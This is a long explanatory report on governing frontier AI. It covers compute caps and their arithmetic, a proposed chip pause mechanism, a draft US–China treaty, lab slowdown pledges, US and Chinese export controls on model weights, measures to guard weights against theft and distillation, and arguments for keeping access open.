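The same records and permits can serve different aims. A scheduler for scarce capacity decides who goes first and tries to keep every chip busy. A cap on run size leaves the chips free for smaller jobs, but the authority must keep a running total of the compute used to train each model. A halt also stops people who have followed the rules, so the authority must be able to reach every large site at about the same time.

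### Sharing time on public computers

Scientists have used centrally scheduled computers for decades. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme holds a yearly competition for time on the department's largest supercomputers. Reviewers judge the science, and the computing centres check that the applicant's software can use a machine of that size. Winners get a budget of node-hours, where a node is a server with several chips. Researchers then submit jobs with time limits, and scheduling software queues each job and ends it when its time is up.

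The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which funds supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany, runs similar competitions. Britain awards time on Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100.

A refusal from any of these programmes denies the applicant free time on that machine but does not forbid the work. The applicant can improve the proposal and try again, or pay a cloud provider. The public machines are also too small for controls on them alone to limit frontier training. If one project had all of Isambard-AI for 90 days, at 40 per cent of peak speed, it could do about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

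China's plan covers far more hardware. Under the "East Data, West Computing" project, which the government launched in 2022, eight regional hubs are to take on much of the country's data-centre work. Western provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu have cheap electricity, so jobs that can tolerate a delay are meant to run there, while services that need instant answers stay near the eastern cities. In 2025 the industry ministry set a goal of linking public computing centres across the country under common standards by 2028. A job refused at one centre in such a network would often run at another, for example in Gansu instead of Shanghai. The plan aims to use capacity efficiently and sets no limit on the size of a training run. But an operator that already directs work between centres would have much of what it needs to enforce a limit, at least at the centres that joined.

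### Calculating the size of a run

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and a developer declares a run on 25,000 H100s for 100 days. The size of the run is:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. An H100's peak is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40 per cent:

25,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second

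9.9 × 10^18 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The run is within the cap. At 50 per cent utilisation, the same chips would do 1.07 × 10^26 operations in the same 100 days and exceed it. The run would reach the cap at 47 per cent, and engineers are always trying to raise utilisation, so the developer's forecast is a poor basis for a permit. At 40 per cent, the run would also reach the cap if it overran by 17 days.

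To be safe, the authority could assume that the chips run at peak speed, but it would then have to stop them after 47 days, when most runs would be less than half the permitted size. Metering each run and stopping it at the limit is fairer, but requires a meter that can be trusted. Scher and colleagues would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so that a developer couldn't make a run look smaller by switching number formats.

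### Runs split between sites and dates

The developer might instead apply for two permits, one for 15,000 H100s in Texas for 100 days and the other for 10,000 in Norway for 150 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, each comes to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the cap. If both sites train the same model, the total is 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP.

Training at different sites doesn't have to happen at the same time. A developer could train a model in Texas in the spring, copy the weights to Norway, and continue training there in the autumn. An authority that adds up computing power by site, customer account or calendar year will miss this. It has to add up all the computing power used to train one set of weights, wherever and whenever it was used.

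Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, warn that splitting a training run also defeats limits on individual chips. They describe a remedy in which a secure "guarantee processor" attaches a receipt to each intermediate result, stating how much computation produced it. An inspector could trace the receipts for a finished model back to the random numbers it started from and add up the total computation. The remedy depends on these processors, which nobody has yet built into a working AI chip.

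In the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the record, partly by re-running some of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, the inspectors don't need to know how they were used.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 876 million H100-hours a year, so to rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for all but 8 per cent of them. If a country has ten such sites, a hidden run could take 0.8 per cent from each, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the hours across all ten. Training across ten sites would waste some computing power, so inspectors could leave a little more time unexplained.

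### The pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button". Manufacturers would give each powerful AI chip a cryptographic identity and enter it in a global registry, which would record the owner, every transfer and the declared use. Governments would set production quotas for chipmakers. Cloud providers would check the identity and project of anyone asking for large amounts of computing power.

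Each chip would also need regular permits to keep working, using the offline licensing described earlier. In normal times the authority could grant these automatically. To start a pause, it would stop renewing them. The pause would take effect only as existing budgets ran out, which could take 75 days with the budgets in the earlier example. Smaller budgets would stop runs sooner, but they would require more paperwork and leave honest users less time to fix a mistake.

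Inspectors would compare the registry with factory output, customs documents and data centre logs, sometimes without warning. If they found undeclared chips, officials could seize them and fine the owner. Other penalties would restrict future supply through the loss of production licences, chipmaking equipment and firmware updates. In some cases, governments could restrict a site's electricity or internet connection.

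The proposal describes a design for a pause without claiming that the political will or all the necessary technology exists. According to the proposal, firmware permits could be ready within a year but would offer weak protection against tampering.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a stricter agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit is below the compute used for some existing models. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

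Under the draft, countries would declare their chips and move them into monitored facilities. Anyone could keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, without monitoring. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so they would be a poor way to train a prohibited model from scratch. But a training run on them would pass the monitoring threshold in about 18 days and could break the limit on further training in six months. The unmonitored clusters are therefore a gap in the draft, even if no one hides a larger one.

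At monitored sites, inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that if inspectors can't establish what hardware is doing, the operator would have to switch it off and let them verify that it stays off. Under the treaty, operators could therefore lose computing power because of uncertainty alone. This is much harsher than a scheduler's refusal and gives operators a strong reason to make their work easy to check.

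If a country broke the agreement, other countries would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then escalate to disrupting that country's development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks.

The treaty's most controversial provision would restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, the low end of the range given earlier. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would in four years achieve what takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. The authority would have to either slow the research or keep lowering the cap, eventually to a level that home computers could reach. The draft would slow research through a list of approved techniques for monitored runs and through interviews with the researchers capable of finding new ones.

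### Who would run the authority

Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would oversee a technical body and approve challenge inspections. New decisions would need both members' agreement. This arrangement reflects which countries have the most advanced AI, but it would seem to let either one block an inspection of itself.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers more gradual arrangements. National regulators could first require developers to give notice of large training runs, then to assess their risks, and eventually to get approval for them. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common safeguards and check that national regulators enforce them. Under a separate agreement, only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced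 chips, which would give the agency leverage.

Belfield's most centralised option is for the United States, its allies and AI companies to carry out the largest training runs as a joint project. This would make the runs easy to count, but the people responsible for refusing a dangerous run would also want its results.

A high compute threshold keeps regulators' workload small. In 2024 Belfield expected them to deal with five to ten companies, each doing one or two frontier runs a year, or at most 20 applications a year. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips can cross in under three weeks, would require a much larger regulatory office.

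### Laboratories that slowed themselves down

In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for something like this machinery in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They requested US support for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The copy in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The employees asked for the ability to slow down but did not yet call for anyone to do so.

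The signatories didn't agree on what to build. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the mechanisms wouldn't become excessive. The letter is good evidence that people who train frontier models think they lack a shared way to slow down, but it doesn't support any particular design.

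In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

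A developer can evidently delay its own training run, at least for six weeks. But the delay covered only that run and did not necessarily leave the chips idle. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic had released new versions of two models on 9 November.

Outsiders also have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. It accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in an October filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. With a registry and permits, an inspector could check the declared start date against the chips' records instead of relying on securities law.

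Amodei wants legislation because voluntary measures don't bind a company that refuses to join. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his proposed law would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release. He prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, but gives no values for them. Such thresholds would target the danger more directly and wouldn't become outdated as algorithms improve. Belfield favors using compute because developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training it. A regulator following Amodei's approach would have to test models repeatedly during training and be ready to stop an expensive run partway through.

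A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would require an agreed measure of intelligence well beyond the human range.

### Undeclared clusters

A central authority can only count the training runs it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller ones are much harder to find. If operators deliberately conceal their data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

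How much this matters depends on the cap. The caps considered here come from four proposals, including the 2025 plans *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The number of chips below is calculated at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Ceiling in FLOP | Where it comes from | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | About 325 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | About 3,250 |
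| 10^26 | The example above | About 32,500 |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | About 325,000 |

Stricter caps limit developers to less dangerous models, but they are harder to enforce. A cluster that could break the 10^27 ceiling in 90 days would be very hard to hide, while one that could break the 10^24 ceiling in that time is far below the size that investigators reliably find. Training more slowly also makes hiding easier because it takes fewer chips. For example, 10,000 H100s could reach 10^26 in about ten months.

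The best response is to look for chips instead of buildings. If the authority tracks every new chip from the factory, it only has to find the existing stock once. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Those would still be enough for many hidden clusters, although intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might find some of them. The 10,000-chip estimate rests on a single open-source analysis, so the true limit could be lower.

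### Countries and companies that carry on

Whoever keeps training while others stop may gain an advantage. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals sometimes restrain themselves but commercial ones rarely do. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, told readers of the employees' letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

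ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. The article concludes that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

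Rough arithmetic supports this. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-fold increase in the computing power used to train top models over 14 years, or about 4.5 times a year. If better algorithms add another factor of three, effective computing power grows about 13.5 times a year. Halving a company's computing power would then set it back by about three months. The delay would probably be longer, because the company would also have less computing power for experiments that improve its algorithms.

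With a six-month lead over China, the United States could accept a cap that delayed it by three months and still be ahead, but a halt lasting years would erase that lead unless China joined it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the lead allowed. Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

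### Computing power used to run models

A cap on training does not limit the running of finished models, which is what most AI chips are used for. A developer at the cap could still give its best model more computation for each answer, or use thousands of copies for AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies heavily on large training runs remaining necessary. They argue that governments should stop training before models are capable enough for such uses to be dangerous, because controlling how people run models would be more invasive.

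It is also getting harder for inspectors to tell whether a model is being trained or run. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and its developers adjust the weights to favour the successful ones. The draft treaty counts this as training, but much of the work is running the model. Scher and Thiergart already doubt that inspectors could reliably classify a hostile state's workloads from measurements such as power consumption. To monitor every copy of a model, they suggest keeping its weights inside a secure data centre and watching the centre closely.

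Amodei's proposed law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability before using the new model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. Nobody could enforce the wait by counting chips, because the same model could be doing safety research or designing its replacement on the same hardware. An inspector would have to understand the work to tell which.

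## Licensing and guarding the transfer of models

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, but the resulting weights fit on a drive small enough to carry out in a pocket. People who want controls on the model itself point to this difference. A country that can't buy the 32,500 H100s needed to finish that run in 90 days could still get the model if someone copied the weights, and it would then need only a few dozen chips to run it.

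A rule about models can also depend on what a particular model is able to do, which a limit on chips can't.

### Five ways a model can leave

A hacker or an employee can steal a model by copying its weights. A thief won't apply for a licence, so only the developer's security can prevent this.

In a sale or licence, the developer knowingly gives the weights to someone else. An export office can therefore review the contract and the named recipient before the developer sends them.

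A developer may also copy its weights to a data centre abroad, usually to serve customers there. The developer still owns the model, but the copy is subject to another country's laws and depends on the data centre's security. An export licence can cover this transfer too, and can set security conditions for the data centre.

In open publication, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. An authority can't check the recipients because there is no list of them, so it can only try to influence the decision to publish.

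In distillation, a rival asks the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so a licence for exporting weights doesn't apply. Only the company that runs the model is in a position to notice.

### The American licence for closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its limits on chips, also created the first US export licence for model weights. The new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including any later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* sets out three exclusions:

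- Weights that someone had already published were free of control.
- A closed model built on published weights was exempt if the extra training came to no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- A closed model was exempt if the most powerful published model had taken more operations to train.

If a company starts from a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 1.5 × 10^25 of its own, it can export the result without a licence, because the 10 per cent allowance is at least 2 × 10^25.

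The last exclusion tied the control to the best open model available. If any company, including a Chinese one, published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the rule would stop covering closed models trained with fewer. This made sense if the aim was to avoid restricting what foreigners could already download. But it meant that an American developer needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Brazil, even though it could publish the same weights online without one.

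The licence requirement covered every destination, but an exception let companies based in 18 favoured countries, such as Canada, receive weights without an individual licence. For companies based elsewhere, BIS would presume that licence applications should be denied. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US controls. For example, a French developer that trained a large enough closed model on H100s in France would have needed US permission to send the weights to Brazil.

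The licence requirement probably never stopped a transfer. In January 2025, BIS believed that no existing model met the threshold, though it expected some to reach it soon. BIS never enforced the requirement, and the rule of 19 November 2026 deleted both ECCN 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights, as Holland & Knight note. BIS kept some indirect control over models through the chips, since a data centre may need a licence if its customers supply models to Chinese companies.

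### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, a month before the American entry disappeared, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Of these, 23 concern AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that exporting the "core technologies" of a large model, such as its weights, source code and architecture, would require a licence if the model passed any one of three thresholds.

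One threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which the American rule used. According to ChinaTalk (2026), no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

Another is a size of 2 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above this, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. These models can be huge without crossing the compute threshold because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token (a word or piece of a word). A common rule of thumb is:

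training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

Take a model with 2.4 trillion weights that uses 95 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The model uses only some of its 2.4 trillion weights for each token. If it used all of them, the same training would take 4.3 × 10^26 operations. A compute threshold alone would therefore miss the largest Chinese models. The size threshold covers them, but a developer can stay under it by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion weights.

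The remaining threshold is "global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top ten at the time of export. The draft names no ranking body. It allows rankings by overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model, so a fairly weak but popular model might qualify. A top-ten threshold doesn't go out of date as a fixed FLOP threshold does, but a company negotiating a sale can't be sure whether its model will need a licence, because the ranking may change before export.

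The draft would also control some models because of their training data. China classes certain sensitive information as "important data" and even more sensitive information as "core data". A company that provides a model as a service could not export it if it was trained on core data, and would need a licence to export it if it was trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by a Beijing law firm, stresses that these controls can apply even if the data never leaves China. One exclusion covers models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, if they meet several other conditions.

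### What China treats as an export

According to the commerce ministry's accompanying statement, putting a restricted Chinese model on infrastructure abroad requires a licence. Foreigners may use such a model without one through an app, an online service or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send questions to another. The statement also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, although these do send some weights out of the country.

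So a Chinese developer could freely serve a bank in Jakarta from servers in Guizhou, but would need permission to install the weights in the bank's own building. This requirement steers foreign customers towards machines that China can supervise.

There would also be exceptions for some transfers of weights. Akin reports that "automatic authorization" may be available for open-source releases and for Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres overseas. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that a ministry spokesperson promised to clear open-source technology immediately on filing, but that an analyst questioned what this would mean in practice. If officials clear every filing, licensing would amount to registration, but they would still have a record of each release and a procedure they could tighten later.

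The two countries' rules would treat the five transfers like this:

| Transfer | US rule of January 2025, now deleted | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A thief would not apply | A thief would not apply |
| Sale or licence abroad | Licence, except in favoured countries | Licence |
| Own data centre abroad | Licence, except in favoured countries | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Open publication | No licence | Licence, possibly automatic; no control once public |
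| Distillation through an interface | No licence | No licence |

### Registration now, licences later

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register with the commerce ministry first, even if the export was already under way. The requirement covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring ownership or actual control of it to a foreign company. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

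The provision on foreign control follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk argues that a similar sale would now fall under export control, wherever the company had moved its headquarters. It also found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration at the draft stage, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license.

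The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, still called the revisions "proposed". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also calls them proposed. It appeared on 3 December, but its wording suggests that the firm wrote it during the consultation. The licence requirement was therefore probably still a draft in early December, with registration in force.

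Developers may already be responding to the draft, which would ban the export of certain AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure and government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to help with cyberattacks. The draft may not have caused these changes, since Alibaba also has a commercial reason to make customers pay for access. But the draft also gives a company with a model above the thresholds a reason to publish its weights before the rule is final, because weights that are already public stay exempt.

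### Thirty days of access for the US government

The United States has meanwhile tried asking developers for access to their models, through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

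Those 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be long before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone in May, the government's access could begin on 30 January.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Storing sensitive model details in federal systems also gives attackers a new target. Letting officials test a model on the developer's own servers would be safer than sending them the weights.

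Critics nevertheless call the arrangement a licensing system, partly because of what followed. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers worldwide because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time.

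The order's disclaimer did not prevent this, because it limits only what officials can do under that section, and Commerce still had its export powers. It is less clear whether Commerce used them properly. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and a person who types questions into a hosted model receives even less. Commerce soon withdrew the directive. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a public body in Shenzhen, lists the withdrawal in its 6 July issue.

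A developer invited to a voluntary review in July would have known that the government had just taken a competitor's products off the market. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the episode affects companies' compliance with the order.

The terms of the review are also secret. A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the administration to publish it, arguing that secrecy favours the largest companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes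 a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders still didn't know in mid-October which models it covered, or whether participating companies could share models with other governments.

A real licence would bar a developer from proceeding without an answer, and nothing in the order does that. The critics are right only if the government would punish a developer that declines, or that releases its model over officials' objections. The June directive makes that fear reasonable, but one directive, since withdrawn, isn't enough to show that the government punishes refusal.

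### Guarding the file

No licence or review helps if someone steals the weights. Developers can make theft harder with a few measures that work best in combination.

The developer can encrypt the stored weights so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. The chips still need the decrypted weights to run the model, so they need access to the key. The developer can set the system to release the key only after attestation verifies a chip's identity and software. This protects copies in storage and in transit better than a copy that is already running.

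Model weights are also easier to guard when there are fewer routes out. If the weights sit on a separate network with two or three approved exits, guards can watch those exits closely. An engineer's laptop, a backup system or a forgotten test server can each become another exit, and closing all of them is tedious and slows down research.

At each exit, the developer can then cap how much data may leave per second. A model with 2 trillion weights, the size in China's draft, takes up 2 terabytes at one byte per weight. That is 16 trillion bits, so:

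16 trillion bits ÷ 10 million bits per second = 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18.5 days

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

The cap slows a theft but doesn't prevent it. It gives the developer 18 days to notice copying that would otherwise finish within a morning, which helps only if someone is watching. A thief can shorten this by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the copy would take a little over nine days and would probably still work quite well. The cap also has to apply to the total from all exits, or the thief will use several at once.

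A busy model, however, has to send out a lot of data. If it produces 100,000 pages of text per second at 3 kilobytes each, it needs 2.4 gigabits per second, enough to transfer the weights out in under two hours. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the weights on machines that pass only short text messages to the public-facing servers, and by capping the bandwidth of each link between them separately.

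The cap also slows legitimate transfers. A developer sending its model to a data centre in Norway won't want to wait 18 days, so it needs a way to lift the cap, such as approval by two people. One employee requests the transfer, another checks the destination and the file, and the system lifts the cap only when both have signed with their own keys. A spy would have to recruit two people or steal two sets of credentials. The measure fails if the second person approves all requests without checking them.

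These network controls do not stop someone from carrying a model out on a portable drive, so the developer also has to control who enters the room and disable the ports on the machines.

Illinois will make protection of this kind a legal duty on 1 January 2027, when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* explains that the act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards that protect their weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The federal government has so far offered help. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI.

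A duty to guard a model's weights applies even before anyone tries to export them, whereas an export licence requirement applies only when someone does. But the duty does not stop the developer from giving the weights to anyone it chooses.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gets around all these defences because it uses the answers that the developer sells. A rival that collected 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, would have 40 gigabytes of text. That is 2 per cent of the size of the weights, and all of it would leave through approved channels.

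Limiting how many questions each customer can ask doesn't help much. Ten million questions spread over 10,000 accounts and 90 days come to about 11 per account per day, which looks like ordinary use. The provider has to notice that the accounts are linked, perhaps because they share a payment method or ask questions in the same systematic order. It can also withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, which is valuable training material, but then honest customers can't see it either.

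Distillation copies a model imperfectly, because a rival learns only how the model responds to the questions the rival asked. The rival still has to do its own training, which a thief with the weights can skip, so controls on chips remain partly effective against distillation.

American rules on this are less developed than those on chips. Executive Order 14409 makes it policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", which could include distillation, but contains no specific rule against it. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed customer checks for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. A similar duty for companies that sell access to models would be the obvious next step, and would at least make it more expensive to open 10,000 false accounts. Requiring a licence for every foreign user would go much further. Anthropic's response in June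 suggests that this would also affect users who don't need one, at least until providers can check nationality quickly.

### After publication

A developer loses control over the model itself once its weights are public. It can't suspend a user, repair a fault in copies that other people have downloaded, or restore safeguards that someone has trained away. Ding and Anderson mention that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The provider of a hosted model could have closed the hackers' accounts, but nobody can do that to a group running its own copy.

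The deleted American export control entry exempted published weights, and the Chinese draft export rules do too. Shivam notes that the draft would not require foreign companies to stop using Chinese models they already have.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points, such as hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 2 terabytes of weights needs at least 25 of them, or four standard eight-GPU servers. Few people have that at home, and a cloud provider can still refuse to rent it to a known criminal. But 32 H100s come to about 500,000 TPP, roughly 4 per cent of the threshold in the November rule, so a Chinese company could rent them abroad without reaching it. Smaller models need even less hardware. Limits on computing power can restrict how many copies someone runs and make it harder to train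 a stronger successor, but they won't keep a determined group from running a single copy.

The better opportunities come earlier, when the developer decides what to train, what to remove and whether to publish. The Chinese company Z.AI carried out security reviews of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. Tencent removed some cyber abilities before releasing Hy4. Both companies acted voluntarily. To take part in such decisions, a government has to see the model before release, which the American framework allows only if the developer agrees. China's draft would require a filing, but officials would have no time to test the model if they cleared the filing immediately. The US government's power to forbid publication outright also depends on how far the Constitution protects weights as speech.

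## The case for leaving access open

If anyone with a few dozen chips can run a published model, restricting chips and models may achieve little and still have serious drawbacks. People who would leave access largely open have different reasons. Some want American companies to sell to as much of the world as possible, some want no one to have the power to decide who may build AI, and some think the effort should go into protecting what attackers target.

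### Selling American chips to the world

In *‘I take full responsibility’*, remarks prepared for US lawmakers on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang argued that the United States benefits most when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Countries that build on it become customers for American models, and Washington gains a say in who gets the most advanced equipment. Restrictions on American suppliers can give Huawei a protected home market, where it can grow and develop rival standards. Huang thinks the United States already made this mistake with 5G networks.

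Software strengthens the argument, because developers write programs for Nvidia's chips on its CUDA platform, and moving them to another maker's chips takes work. A company in Jakarta that starts with Nvidia or Huawei chips will probably stay with them. President Trump followed similar reasoning in July 2025 when he ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications.

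Huang does not want every sale allowed. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), he repeated that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks reminded him at the hearing that Nvidia had lobbied against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had opened the hearing by saying that the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

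India's Param supercomputer is a precedent for Huang's warning, since India built it while Washington argued over the Cray. Chinese experts make the same prediction about AI chips in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), though a state-run newspaper has its own reasons to say that American pressure backfires. But Beijing restricted imports of the H200 after Washington approved them, so Huawei would have had some protection at home anyway. The market-share argument is more convincing for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, whose governments are not trying to replace Nvidia, if Huawei has chips to spare for them.

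### Open models and concentrated power

Huang also defends open models, arguing that researchers can examine them for safety and security problems and start-ups can build on them without depending on a handful of companies. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, since anyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* notes that the company announced new open models of its own that week and owns Hugging Face, a site where people download models.

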